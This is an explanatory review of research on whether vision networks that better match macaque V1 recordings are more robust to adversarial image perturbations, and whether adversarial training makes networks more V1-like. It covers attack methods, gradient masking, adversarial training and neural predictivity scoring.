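# Whether brain-likeness scores predict adversarial robustness across vision models

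## How similarity to the brain and adversarial robustness are measured

An image-classification network takes in the pixels of a photograph and returns a category, such as "school bus". Engineers build these networks for accuracy, but neuroscientists also use them as models of the visual system, because the responses inside a trained network partly match the responses of neurons in a monkey's brain to the same pictures. However, networks and primates respond very differently to photographs altered to fool the network. Someone who knows the network can compute a change to a photograph of a school bus that is too faint for a person to notice but makes the network return a different category.

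Some networks match brain recordings better than others, and some are more robust to adversarially altered images. These alterations have little effect on primate vision, so networks that process images more like primates do might also resist them. The evidence for this is mixed. In 2020, Dapello, Marques and colleagues found that networks with a closer match to primary visual cortex were much more robust, while Hoak, Li and McDaniel, in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, found only a weak relation between average brain-likeness and robustness across 144 models. The two studies used different brain scores, attacks and sets of networks, so interpreting their results requires knowing how brain-likeness and robustness are measured.

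### Adversarial perturbations and robust accuracy

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a network misclassify it. For an image x (a list of pixel values between 0 and 1) with correct label y, a perturbation δ succeeds if the network assigns x + δ to any class other than y and the size of δ stays within a limit, ε.

Researchers can measure the size of a perturbation with different norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L-infinity limit lets the attacker alter every pixel a little. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, so an L1 limit allows large changes to a few pixels.

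Ordinary image files store 256 brightness levels, so a change of 1/255 is one level. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust networks, allows an L-infinity change of 4/255 on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Research on brain-likeness often uses far smaller limits. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (Kong, Margalit and colleagues, 2022) uses 1/1020 for L-infinity, 0.15 for L2 and 40 for L1. Its L-infinity limit is a quarter of one brightness level, which is one-sixteenth of the RobustBench limit and finer than an ordinary 8-bit file can record. The limits are this small because larger perturbations reduce most networks to chance accuracy, leaving no differences in robustness to correlate with brain-likeness. However, a network that counts as robust at this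 scale may have almost no robustness at 4/255.

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack of a stated size. Croce and colleagues stress that this is only an upper bound on the share that no allowed perturbation could make the model misclassify, because a weak attack can miss perturbations that would succeed. Researchers rely on attacks because computing the exact share is intractable for networks of realistic size.

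### How attacks work, and how they mislead

For years the usual test was projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) put at the centre of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It exploits the machinery that trains networks in the first place. Training relies on a loss, a number that rises as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image tells the attacker which way to nudge each pixel to make the loss rise fastest. PGD takes a small step in that direction, pulls the image back inside the size limit if the step has carried it out, and repeats. For an L-infinity limit the update is

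$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, L for the loss, α for the step size and Π for the pull back to the nearest allowed image. Kong and colleagues ran 20 such steps, each a tenth of the size limit.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

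Gradient-based attacks can fail on a vulnerable model because its gradients are uninformative, a problem called gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven depended on gradient masking. They broke six completely and one partially. Some of the defences used operations with no usable derivative, and others added randomness, which makes any single gradient a poor estimate of the average gradient. A network that adds noise to its own responses to imitate real neurons can have the same problem.

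Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that something is wrong with the gradients. One is that a single big step works better than many small ones, and another is that an attack without gradients beats an attack with them. A third is that the network still classifies images correctly when the attacker may change them without limit, which should reduce any classifier's accuracy to zero.

Masking can also arise by accident. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show that multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged, but the probability of the chosen class rounds to 1 and the gradient of the standard loss rounds to 0, so PGD has no gradient to follow. In one published model, the gradient had vanished for nearly every pixel, and dividing the outputs by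 a constant gave a much lower and more accurate estimate of its robustness. PGD's fixed step size was another weakness, because a bad choice leaves the search stuck.

Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images where the earlier ones failed. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. One uses the standard loss, and the other uses a loss that doesn't change when the network's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, only the network's outputs on trial images. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was below the published figure in all but two cases, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%.

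RobustBench still bases its leaderboard ranking on AutoAttack, according to Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They object to testing at a single limit on perturbation size. When they varied the L-infinity limit, ε, on ImageNet, all ten models they compared moved at least two places in the ranking. If the ranking depends that strongly on ε, correlations between robustness and other measures may too. Hoak and colleagues used AutoAttack at three sizes, from 0.25/255 to 1/255, while Kong and colleagues relied on PGD.

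### Adversarial training

The defence that has lasted best is also the most direct. Adversarial training trains a network on perturbed images, recomputed at each step to maximise its error. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

For each image, the attack finds the allowed change δ that makes the loss as high as possible (the inner maximum), and training finds the weights θ that make the average of these worst-case losses as low as possible (the outer minimum). In practice, the trainer runs a few steps of PGD against the current network, updates the weights on the resulting images with their correct labels, and repeats this with the next batch. Kong and colleagues note that training can take K + 1 times as long with K attack steps per batch.

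Athalye and colleagues found no sign of gradient masking in networks trained this way, but the protection is partial. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories, the best network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks. The protection also depends on the kind of perturbation used in training, so a network trained only against L-infinity changes gains limited robustness to changes measured in other norms.

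### The visual areas

In primates, visual signals enter the cortex at V1, the primary visual cortex, and pass through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, or IT. Neuroscientists call this route the ventral stream and associate it with recognising objects. Neurons in later areas respond to larger parts of the visual field and to more complicated patterns.

A V1 neuron responds to a small patch of the scene, most strongly when the patch contains an edge or grating of a particular orientation and spatial frequency. Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles per degree of visual angle, so finer patterns have higher frequencies. Most V1 neurons respond best to a middle range. In the older macaque measurements that Kong and colleagues use as a reference, about three quarters of the neurons respond best to frequencies between 1.4 and 5.6 cycles per degree, and few respond best to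 higher ones.

V2 neurons respond to many of the same features as V1 neurons, but also to texture, the statistical regularities that make a surface such as bark recognisable. Many V4 neurons respond to curves, colour and fragments of outline, but no simple description covers the whole area, and Berrios and Deza (2022) still call it a mystery in *Joint Rotational Invariance and Adversarial Training of a Dual-Stream Transformer*. IT neurons respond to whole objects and faces, and their responses are fairly tolerant of changes in position and size. A linear classifier can read an object's category from their joint activity.

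### Neural predictivity

A brain-likeness score is any number that measures a model's similarity to recorded brain responses. The most common is neural predictivity, which measures how well a linear map from a model's internal responses predicts recorded neural responses to images that were not used to fit the map. Kong and colleagues use a typical procedure for V1.

1. Record neurons. They used existing recordings from two macaques. Each image appeared for 60 milliseconds, and an electrode array picked up the spikes between 40 and 100 milliseconds after it appeared. The final data cover 166 neurons and 6,250 images.
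2. Run the same images through the network and take the responses of one layer. A layer can hold an enormous number of values, so they first compressed each layer to at most 1,000 principal components, the directions along which its responses vary most.
3. Fit a linear map from the layer to the neurons by partial least squares regression. This method finds a small number of weighted sums of the layer's values (here 25) that vary most closely with the neural response, and predicts the response from those. Ordinary regression with 1,000 inputs and noisy data would fit much of the noise. The fit used 75% of the images.
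4. Predict the responses to the other 25% and compute the correlation between prediction and recording. They repeated this over 20 random splits.
5. Correct for neural noise. A neuron shown the same image twice doesn't respond identically, so even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1. They divided each neuron's correlation by the square root of its reliability, which they estimated from repeated presentations. The median reliability was 0.428, with a square root of about 0.65, so for a typical neuron a raw correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.61.

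The layer's score is the median over neurons, and the network's score is usually that of its best layer. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2019) scored V4 and IT in much the same way, using 2,560 images of objects pasted onto random backgrounds and recordings from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT.

The linear map can give a large weight to a feature that is weak in the layer and a tiny weight to one that dominates it. High predictivity therefore shows that the layer contains the information the neurons carry, but the layer may also contain much other information, any of which an attacker can use.

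### Other scores, and the Brain-Score average

Representational similarity analysis, which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed in 2008, compares a model with the brain without fitting a map between them. For every pair of images, the researcher computes how different the two response patterns are, first in the brain and then in the model. The score is the correlation between the two resulting tables of dissimilarities. A model scores well if images that produce similar responses in the brain also produce similar responses in the model, whatever its individual units do.

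Another family of benchmarks compares distributions of single-neuron properties. Kong and colleagues showed networks 1,000 striped patches of varying orientation, phase and spatial frequency, recorded which frequency activated each artificial neuron most, and compared the distribution of these preferred frequencies with that of real V1 neurons. Their score is 1 minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so identical distributions score 1. The same score can be computed for preferred orientation, receptive-field size or how strongly surrounding stimuli suppress a response.

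Brain-Score is a public platform that runs vision models through many such tests. The neural benchmarks Hoak and colleagues took from it include ten regression scores across the four areas, five scores based on representational similarity, and 22 comparisons of single-neuron properties in V1. There are also behavioural benchmarks, such as whether a model makes the same mistakes as people, and engineering benchmarks, such as accuracy on blurred or noisy photographs.

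The overall Brain-Score is an average, and the scores it includes have changed, so Brain-Scores from different years are not the same quantity. In 2019 Kubilius and colleagues averaged four scores: V4, IT, behaviour, and the timing with which IT responses settle on an object's category. In the 2022 competition results that Berrios and Deza report, the average covered V1, V2, V4, IT and behaviour.

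Average brain-likeness scores also hide differences between brain areas. Berrios and Deza's best network and a rival with a built-in V1-like front end scored nearly the same overall (0.488 and 0.492), but the rival scored higher on V1 (0.531 to 0.493) and lower on V4 (0.471 to 0.514). If robustness depends on one area more than another, the overall average is a poor way to predict it.

### What "predict" can mean

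Whether brain-likeness predicts robustness is really three questions.

One question is whether networks with higher brain scores also have higher robust accuracy. The answer depends on which networks are compared. Kong and colleagues' pool had 26 networks with ordinary training and 14 with some form of robustness training. If the robustness-trained group scores higher on both measures, the correlation across all 40 can be strong even when brain scores do little to predict which of the ordinarily trained networks are more robust.

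A matched pair is two networks with the same architecture, one trained normally and one trained for robustness, so architecture cannot explain a difference in their brain scores. Berrios and Deza trained one such pair, and the average Brain-Score was 0.442 with normal training and 0.462 with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network was also less accurate on unaltered ImageNet photographs (64.60%, compared with 83.05%), so the two networks differ in more than robustness. Such a pair tests how robustness training affects brain-likeness, but not whether brain-likeness affects robustness.

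Testing whether brain-likeness causes robustness requires changing brain-likeness directly. In 2019, Li and colleagues did this by training networks to classify images while pushing their internal representations towards those measured in mouse visual cortex. If robust accuracy rises after such a change, that is much stronger evidence of a causal link than any correlation. It still isn't conclusive, because the intervention may also change something simpler, such as how much fine detail the network uses.

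### From r to variance explained

Some papers report a correlation across models as r and others as R², the share of variance explained. For a straight-line fit with one predictor, R² is r squared. Dapello and colleagues reported an r of 0.85 for V1, so the V1 score accounts for about 72% of the variance in robust accuracy among their models (0.85² = 0.7225). The highest R² that Hoak and colleagues found for average neural alignment was 0.094, which corresponds to an r of about 0.31. The first result is less than three times the second when both are expressed as r, but nearly eight times the second when both are expressed as R².

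A third way to read the same numbers is to compare the typical error when guessing a network's robust accuracy from its brain score with the typical error when always guessing the pool's average robust accuracy.

| r across models | Variance explained | Typical error left, against guessing the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4% | 98% |
| 0.31 | 9% | 95% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 87% |
| 0.70 | 49% | 71% |
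| 0.85 | 72% | 53% |

Even at r = 0.85 about half the original uncertainty remains, and at 0.31 the brain score hardly helps at all.

Squaring a correlation removes its sign, so R² alone doesn't show whether more brain-like models were more or less robust. Rank correlations, which Hoak and colleagues use for individual benchmarks, measure how closely two orderings agree and can't be converted into variance explained on the original scale. The r in a neural predictivity score is a separate quantity that compares predicted with recorded responses across images for one network. A network can score 0.6 on it whether or not such scores are related to robustness.

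## The case that a closer match to V1 signals robustness

The change that makes a network misread a school bus usually looks nothing like the category the network reports instead. Dapello, Marques and colleagues, in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), took this as a sign that networks rely partly on visual features that people don't use. An attacker can then change those features a great deal while changing almost nothing that a person would notice. A network whose early layers extract the same features as V1 should give the attacker less to exploit, so networks that predict V1 responses better should be harder to fool. In their words, "the more biological a CNN's 'V1' is, the more adversarially robust it is". (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, slides small filters across the image, and its "V1" here is the layer that best predicts V1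 neurons.)

The group included Martin Schrimpf and James DiCarlo, two of the creators of Brain-Score, and David Cox of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. They hoped that neuroscience could help make networks robust without the heavy computation of adversarial training, and later built networks whose first stage simulates V1. Marques is still pursuing the idea. *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2025) extends the simulation to the visual processing that comes before the cortex.

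The argument assumes that V1 is where primates discard the features that attackers exploit. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer wrote that it wasn't clear that human robustness comes from V1 at all. Another asked whether people really are robust to white-box attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the target system. Nobody can compute a gradient through a human brain to design such an attack, so comparing people with networks puts the networks at a somewhat unfair disadvantage.

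The argument also depends on neural predictivity falling when a layer contains the unwanted features. It may not fall, because a layer can score well and still contain fragile detail that has no counterpart in V1. In practice, though, the linear map has limited capacity and picks up strong signals more easily than faint ones, so fragile detail that dominates a layer may well lower its score. Experiments are needed to show whether the drop is large enough to matter.

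### Thirty networks and 102 neurons

Dapello and colleagues collected 30 publicly available CNNs, all trained on ImageNet. Most came from eight architecture families that were standard at the time: AlexNet, VGG, ResNet, ResNeXt, DenseNet, SqueezeNet, ShuffleNet and MnasNet. Three were versions of ResNet50 with adversarial training against L-infinity changes of up to 4/255, L-infinity changes of up to 8/255, or L2 changes of up to 3. The other 27 had no adversarial training, although one was trained on images with added noise and altered textures.

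The researchers used existing recordings from 102 single neurons in macaque V1. The monkeys had viewed 450 images, each four degrees of visual angle across, some of noise and some of synthetic textures that resemble natural ones. The researchers fitted a partial least squares map from each network to the neurons on nine tenths of the images and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every image had been used for testing. They chose each network's V1 layer on one part of the dataset and scored it on another, so that the choice of layer couldn't inflate the score. The score is the share of the neurons' response variance that the network explains.

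To measure robustness, they attacked every network with PGD under the L-infinity, L2 and L1 norms and averaged the three robust accuracies. They used the same very small perturbation limits that Kong and colleagues later adopted.

Across the 30 networks, the correlation between V1 explained variance and robust accuracy was 0.85. The attacks barely affected the three adversarially trained networks, which is unsurprising because these networks had trained on perturbations at least 16 times as large. More surprisingly, all three also explained more V1 variance than any of the other 27, although their training used no neural data.

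### What the checks rule out

A correlation of this kind can arise for dull reasons, and Dapello and colleagues tested three of them.

| Networks | Robustness measure | r | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Robust accuracy, weak attacks | 0.85 | 72% |
| All 30 | The same, divided by clean accuracy | 0.94 | 88% |
| 27 without adversarial training | Robust accuracy, weak attacks | 0.73 | 53% |
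| All 30 | Robust accuracy, attacks four times as large | 0.82 | 67% |

Differences in clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) don't produce the correlation between V1 match and robustness. A network that gets 75% of unaltered images right will score higher under attack than one that gets 55% right if both lose the same share of their correct answers. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy removes this advantage, because it gives the share of correct answers that survive the attack. With this measure, the correlation rose to 0.94.

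The rise is probably partly due to the adversarially trained networks, which are more robust but less accurate on clean images. An ordinary ResNet50 had a clean accuracy of 75.6% and a robust accuracy, averaged over weak and strong attacks, of 16.4%, so it kept about 22% of its correct answers. The version trained at 4/255 went from 62.4% to 52.3% and kept about 84%. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy adjusts for these networks' lower clean accuracy and moves them even further from the rest, which makes a correlation that already depends partly on them look stronger.

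Those three networks sit at the top of both scales, so they might have produced the correlation by themselves. Without them, the correlation was 0.73. This is the most informative result in the analysis, because it shows that the V1 score still correlates with robustness among networks not trained against attacks.

The last check varies the size of the attack. Dapello and colleagues had chosen limits that spread the standard networks apart, so the correlation might have existed only at that setting. It was still 0.82 with perturbations four times as large. However, attacks of that size push standard networks close to chance, so most of the correlation comes from the adversarially trained networks. Suppose that 27 networks had the same robust accuracy, and that three others had much higher robust accuracy and V1 scores three standard deviations higher on average. The correlation across all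 30 would be about 0.67, even though the V1 score predicted nothing among the 27. The 0.82 is higher than that, but it can't show that the pattern among standard networks holds under stronger attacks. Neither can the 0.73, which comes from the weak attacks.

### A second set of neurons

Kong and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 with 40 networks and found a correlation of 0.772, which accounts for about 60% of the variance. Their 26 standard networks added several designs to the earlier list, including Inception, MobileNet and a ResNet-50 that had learned its features without category labels. Some of their 14 robust networks were trained by methods other than plain adversarial training, such as penalising the network when its loss rises steeply around a training image.

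The 166 neurons came from an entirely different dataset, which Cadena and colleagues published in 2019. Two macaques viewed 1,450 natural scenes and 5,800 synthetic images built to share the scenes' statistics. The images covered about two degrees of the visual field, half the width of those in the 2020 analysis.

Kong and colleagues also assumed a different scale. A network's input has a size in pixels but none in degrees, so researchers must decide how much of the visual field it represents. That decision determines whether a filter counts as fine or coarse when compared with a V1 neuron. Dapello and colleagues assumed eight degrees. Kong and colleagues assumed 6.4, so they shrank each image to 40 by 40 pixels and surrounded it with blank space. The correlation appeared in both studies, so it doesn't depend on one choice of scale or on one set of monkeys and pictures.

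The correlation doesn't depend entirely on the fitting method either. When Kong and colleagues replaced partial least squares with ridge regression, which uses all the inputs but penalises large weights, the correlation was 0.696. The variance explained fell from about 60% to 48%, but the relationship remained clear. Both methods favour the strong signals in a layer over the faint ones, so the comparison doesn't show what the correlation would be with a map that treated them equally.

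Kong and colleagues changed much less about the robustness tests. They used the same attack at the same three sizes, and their standard networks included seven of the eight families in the 2020 pool. Some individual networks were probably identical, since both groups drew on public collections of trained models. The replication is therefore good evidence that the result doesn't depend on 102 particular neurons, but much weaker evidence that it would hold for other networks or attacks.

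The correlation of 0.772 is also harder to interpret because robust networks made up 35% of the pool in 2022, up from 10% in 2020. Kong and colleagues found in matched pairs that adversarial training raises V1 predictivity, so part of their correlation must reflect the difference between robust and standard networks. They don't report a separate correlation for their 26 standard networks, so the 0.73 correlation from 2020 has no direct replication.

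### How much weight the correlations can bear

Both pools consist of CNNs, mostly from design families introduced between 2012 and 2019. Neither includes vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. The correlations therefore don't show whether V1 scores predict robustness in networks that process images differently from CNNs. A CNN's first layer usually learns filters that resemble the oriented edge detectors of V1, so the V1 score may measure how well a network does something that nearly all CNNs do in some form. In other networks, robustness could occur without this similarity to V1, and the similarity could occur without robustness.

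The networks are also not independent data points. A ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 share their building blocks, their training images and most of their training recipe, so they may well have similar V1 scores and similar robustness. The reported p-values assume independence. If the 27 networks behind the 0.73 were independent, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from 0.48 to 0.87. If each of the eight families contributed only one independent observation, it would run from 0.05 to 0.95. The second interval is too wide, because members of a family do differ, but the true uncertainty lies between the two. A positive relationship among standard CNNs of this era is likely, but its strength is much less certain than a p-value of about 0.00002 makes it seem.

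The size of the attacks also affects what "robust" means in the result. For a very small L-infinity limit ε, the highest loss an attacker can reach is roughly

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \varepsilon \,\lVert \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y) \rVert_1$$

where the last term is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. At this scale, an attack mostly measures how steeply the loss rises around each image, compared with how confidently the network chose the right category. Standard networks differ in this, and V1 scores go along with the differences. Standard networks fail at larger sizes anyway, so among them the 0.73 is about degrees of fragility.

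Several NeurIPS reviewers worried more that Dapello and colleagues had relied on PGD attacks. This is a serious concern for their networks with a simulated V1, which add random noise to their own responses, because noise can mask the gradients that PGD follows. It matters less for the correlation, which was calculated without those networks. Gradient masking could still have inflated the robust accuracy of some of the 30 networks it did include, but it could have created the correlation only if it was more common in networks with high V1 scores. If it were unrelated to V1 score, it would weaken the correlation.

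Ordinary image corruptions pose a harder problem. People recognise objects easily through moderate noise, blur and snow, so if a better V1 match meant that a network relied on the features people use, it should help with these corruptions too. The ResNet50 with adversarial training at 4/255 had a better V1 score than any standard network, but its accuracy on corrupted photographs was 32.3%, compared with 38.8% for an ordinary ResNet50. The network trained on noise and altered textures reached 52.6% on corrupted photographs, but its 17.3% under adversarial attack was barely better than the ordinary network's 16.4%, and its V1 score was below those of all three adversarially trained networks. One reviewer had asked for the correlation between V1 scores and robustness to corruptions across the whole pool, which would be stronger evidence than two examples. Still, these examples fit poorly with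 the idea that a high V1 score signals human-like vision in general, and better with a narrower link between V1 scores and resistance to tiny, carefully chosen changes.

Even the networks with the best V1 scores left more than half of the response variance unexplained, so calling them V1-like means only that they matched V1 better than the others did. Dapello and colleagues' simulated V1 explained 37.5% of the variance, which put it in the middle of the range for the adversarially trained networks.

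A correlation of 0.73 would be useful to someone choosing among standard CNNs of this period. Estimating a network's robust accuracy from its V1 score would leave a typical error about 68% as large as always guessing the average. But the correlation doesn't explain why networks with higher V1 scores tend to be more robust. The cause might be some simpler property they share, such as less sensitivity to fine detail. Dapello and colleagues called the nature of the relationship "far from resolved". When they compared two versions of their hybrid network, the one with simulated neural noise was far more robust than the one without, although both explained V1 responses about equally well.

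## The case that robustness training produces V1-like networks

Adversarial training uses labelled photographs and computed perturbations but no brain recordings. Even so, networks trained this way usually predict V1 responses better than the same networks with ordinary training. The correlation between V1 scores and robustness may therefore exist partly because robustness training improves the match to V1.

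The 2020 study gave an early sign of this. Its three adversarially trained ResNet50s had the best V1 scores of the 30 networks, and they predicted V1 about as well as a simulated V1 that Dapello and colleagues had built to match the biology. The simulation uses a bank of Gabor filters, each of which responds to a small patch of grating with a particular orientation and spatial frequency. The researchers took the filters' orientations, sizes and frequencies from measurements of real V1 neurons. When they instead used an earlier study's settings, which matched those measurements less closely, the variance the simulation explained fell from 37.5% to 29.6%.

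### Two matched pairs

Kong and colleagues tested the effect directly by comparing standard networks with adversarially trained versions of the same architecture. One pair used a ResNet-50 trained against L2 changes of up to 3, and the other used a ResNet-18 trained against L-infinity changes of up to 0.5/255, or half of one brightness level. The study scored both pairs on the 166 macaque neurons from its larger comparison.

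The adversarially trained ResNet-50 predicted most individual neurons better than the standard one, so the higher median didn't come from a few unusual cells. Predictions were best in layers between the shallow and middle parts of the networks, as one would expect for an early visual area. The adversarially trained networks did better in those layers, and the difference was significant for both architectures (p < 0.01).

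Kong and colleagues calculated these p-values by resampling the neurons 10,000 times, so the gain would probably appear with a different sample of similar neurons. But because each pair contained only one network of each kind, the test can't measure how much the result would vary between training runs with different random starts.

The gain also appeared over a wide range of training perturbations. V1 predictivity rose as the L2 limit used in training increased from zero, then levelled off once the limit reached about 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over a standard 224 by 224 colour image, alters each value by about a third of a brightness level. Training at higher limits makes networks robust to larger perturbations without improving their V1 scores, so a V1 score can't distinguish a network trained at 0.5 from one trained at 3.

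The matched pairs don't establish that other kinds of robustness training also make networks more V1-like. Kong and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 with TRADES, which penalises a network when a perturbation changes its output probabilities, and another with input-gradient regularisation, which penalises a loss that rises steeply around a training image. Both networks were in the pool of 40, but the researchers tested the V1 gain statistically only for ordinary adversarial training.

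### How large the gain is

Pogoncheff, Granley and Beyeler (2023), in *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture*, give scores before and after adversarial training, which show the size of the effect better than a p-value does. They added four components modelled on the visual system to a ResNet50. The most influential was cortical magnification, which devotes more of the network to the centre of the image, as V1 does. They then retrained the two versions with the best V1 scores, using "free" adversarial training, a faster variant that reuses gradients over several training steps.

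They measured V1 predictivity with the 102 neurons from the 2020 study and calculated a tuning score, which compares the network's distributions of 22 response properties with V1's.

| Network | V1 predictivity | V1 tuning score | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 0.295 | 0.805 | 61.3% |
| With cortical magnification only | 0.370 | 0.805 | 54.8% |
| With all four components | 0.357 | 0.852 | 55.1% |
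| The same, adversarially trained | 0.430 | 0.829 | 44.8% |
| With three components | 0.353 | 0.857 | 54.3% |
| The same, adversarially trained | 0.430 | 0.819 | 44.8% |

Adversarial training raised V1 predictivity by 0.073 in one network and 0.077 in the other, an increase of slightly more than a fifth in each. Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain this, because the scores from three runs of the ordinary ResNet50 had a standard deviation of only 0.003. The choice of layer can't explain it either, since Pogoncheff and colleagues always treated the same layer as the network's V1.

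However, cortical magnification alone raised predictivity by 0.075 without adversarial training, and it didn't improve accuracy on corrupted images. A gain of this size is therefore not unique to robustness training.

The tuning scores fell in both networks, which is harder to reconcile with the claim that adversarial training makes networks V1-like. The networks' responses predicted individual neurons better after adversarial training, but their units became less like V1 neurons. Both can happen because the linear map used for prediction can recombine the units. Brain-Score's overall V1 score averages the two measures, so its rise from 0.605 to 0.629 and 0.625 doesn't show that the tuning scores fell.

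### Tests on AlexNet and beyond

Two later papers compare a standard AlexNet, a small convolutional network from 2012, with one trained against L2 changes of up to 3. The adversarially trained network predicted V1 and V2 better in both *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (Parthasarathy, Hénaff and Simoncelli, 2023) and *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity* (Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli, 2026). Yerxa and colleagues also tested an AlexNet with random weights and found that ordinary training improved its V1 predictions only modestly. Learning to recognise objects evidently does little to improve the match to V1, so another kind of training could improve it much more.

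Hand-built filter models, such as a simple bank of oriented filters, still predicted V1 better than every trained AlexNet, including the adversarially trained one, so "V1-like" is a relative term here. Parthasarathy and colleagues suspect that the gap arises mainly because each filter in AlexNet's first layer covers only a small patch of the image.

These results add less independent evidence than they seem to, because both papers used the same publicly available adversarially trained AlexNet and the same 102 V1 neurons. The 2020 study and Pogoncheff and colleagues also used those neurons. All the evidence in the five papers therefore comes from two sets of V1 recordings and a few convolutional networks.

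Parthasarathy and colleagues ranked 103 V2 neurons by how well a hand-built V1 model explained them, to see which ones the adversarially trained AlexNet predicted better. The AlexNet beat even the V1 model on the most V1-like quarter of the neurons, but on the least V1-like quarter it fell about five percentage points behind a network they had trained another way. They concluded that adversarial training improves predictions of V2 mainly through the neurons that behave like V1 neurons.

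Adversarial training also did little to reproduce a characteristic property of V2, its stronger response to natural textures than to noise with the same spatial frequencies. Parthasarathy and colleagues ranked 15 types of texture by how much they enhanced responses. The ranking from their own network correlated with V2's at 0.90, compared with 0.56 for the adversarially trained AlexNet and 0.58 for the standard one. The benefit of adversarial training seems to be concentrated in early visual features. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), nine adversarially trained networks showed no improvement in similarity to V4 and IT.

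There is little evidence from other kinds of network. In the transformer pair trained by Berrios and Deza, adversarial training slightly raised the score, but that score averages V1 with other benchmarks. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) tests CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, on human brain scans. Mapping the scans to the model's representation of the image gave better results with adversarially robust versions of CLIP than with the standard version. Neural predictivity maps in the opposite direction, from the model to the brain, and the CLIP result doesn't isolate V1. Whether adversarial training raises V1 predictivity in transformers is still unknown.

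### What a matched pair can't separate

A matched pair is stronger evidence than a correlation across models because it comes from an intervention that changes the training but keeps the architecture and the source of the images the same. If the V1 score rises by more than chance variation would produce, the change in training caused it.

Adversarial training alters much more than robustness, so it is harder to say which part of the change was responsible. It lowers accuracy on unaltered images, makes the network's outputs change more gradually as the image changes, and shifts the features the network relies on. Lower accuracy is probably not the main cause. Parthasarathy and colleagues found that, across the models on Brain-Score, recognition accuracy had no correlation, or a slightly negative one, with how well the models explained V1 and V2. The other changes are difficult to separate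 from robustness itself.

A network can get the same V1 gain without adversarial training. Parthasarathy and colleagues trained the first two stages of an AlexNet separately and without category labels. They trained each stage to respond similarly to two distorted versions of the same image patch, while keeping its features from duplicating one another. The first stage used small patches with mild distortions, and the second used patches twice as large with stronger distortions.

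The first stage explained about as much V1 variance as the adversarially trained AlexNet, and about 2 to 4 percentage points more than the other networks without robustness training. Yerxa and colleagues later trained three stages on simulated video, and their network also performed similarly to the adversarially trained one.

Parthasarathy and colleagues argue that ordinary training constrains the early layers too little. Because it optimizes only the network's final output, the early layers can learn almost any features that help the later ones. On this account, adversarial training is one of several ways to add the missing constraint, and robustness has no special connection with V1.

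The layerwise experiments don't fully rule out a role for robustness, though. Parthasarathy and colleagues added random noise to one version of each patch but not to the other, so their network also learned to ignore small changes in pixel values. Their main ablation experiments vary the patch size, the distortions and the loss but keep the noise. Yerxa and colleagues added noise to their video frames too. Some of the V1 gain may therefore come from learning to be stable under small changes, which adversarial training also teaches.

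The noise-trained AlexNet that Parthasarathy and colleagues included supports this suspicion, because it matched V1 about as well as the adversarially trained one. Training on noise doesn't always give much protection against attacks. It gave little to the ResNet50 in the 2020 study, although that network also had a lower V1 score than the adversarially trained ones. The V1 gain may depend on a general insensitivity to small changes and not require resistance to worst-case changes.

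### Why V1 might have these properties

Kong and colleagues suggest that some properties of V1 may have arisen because they protect vision against high-frequency noise and very small changes in the input. This is a normative explanation, one that accounts for a biological property by the purpose it serves. If training a network for robustness alone makes it more like V1, then a need for robustness might have shaped V1 as well.

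They also draw on a theory that Stringer and colleagues published in 2019. It concerns the eigenspectrum of a population of neurons, meaning how quickly the variance of their responses falls from one principal component to the next. In V1 the variance of the nth component is roughly proportional to

$$n^{-\alpha}$$

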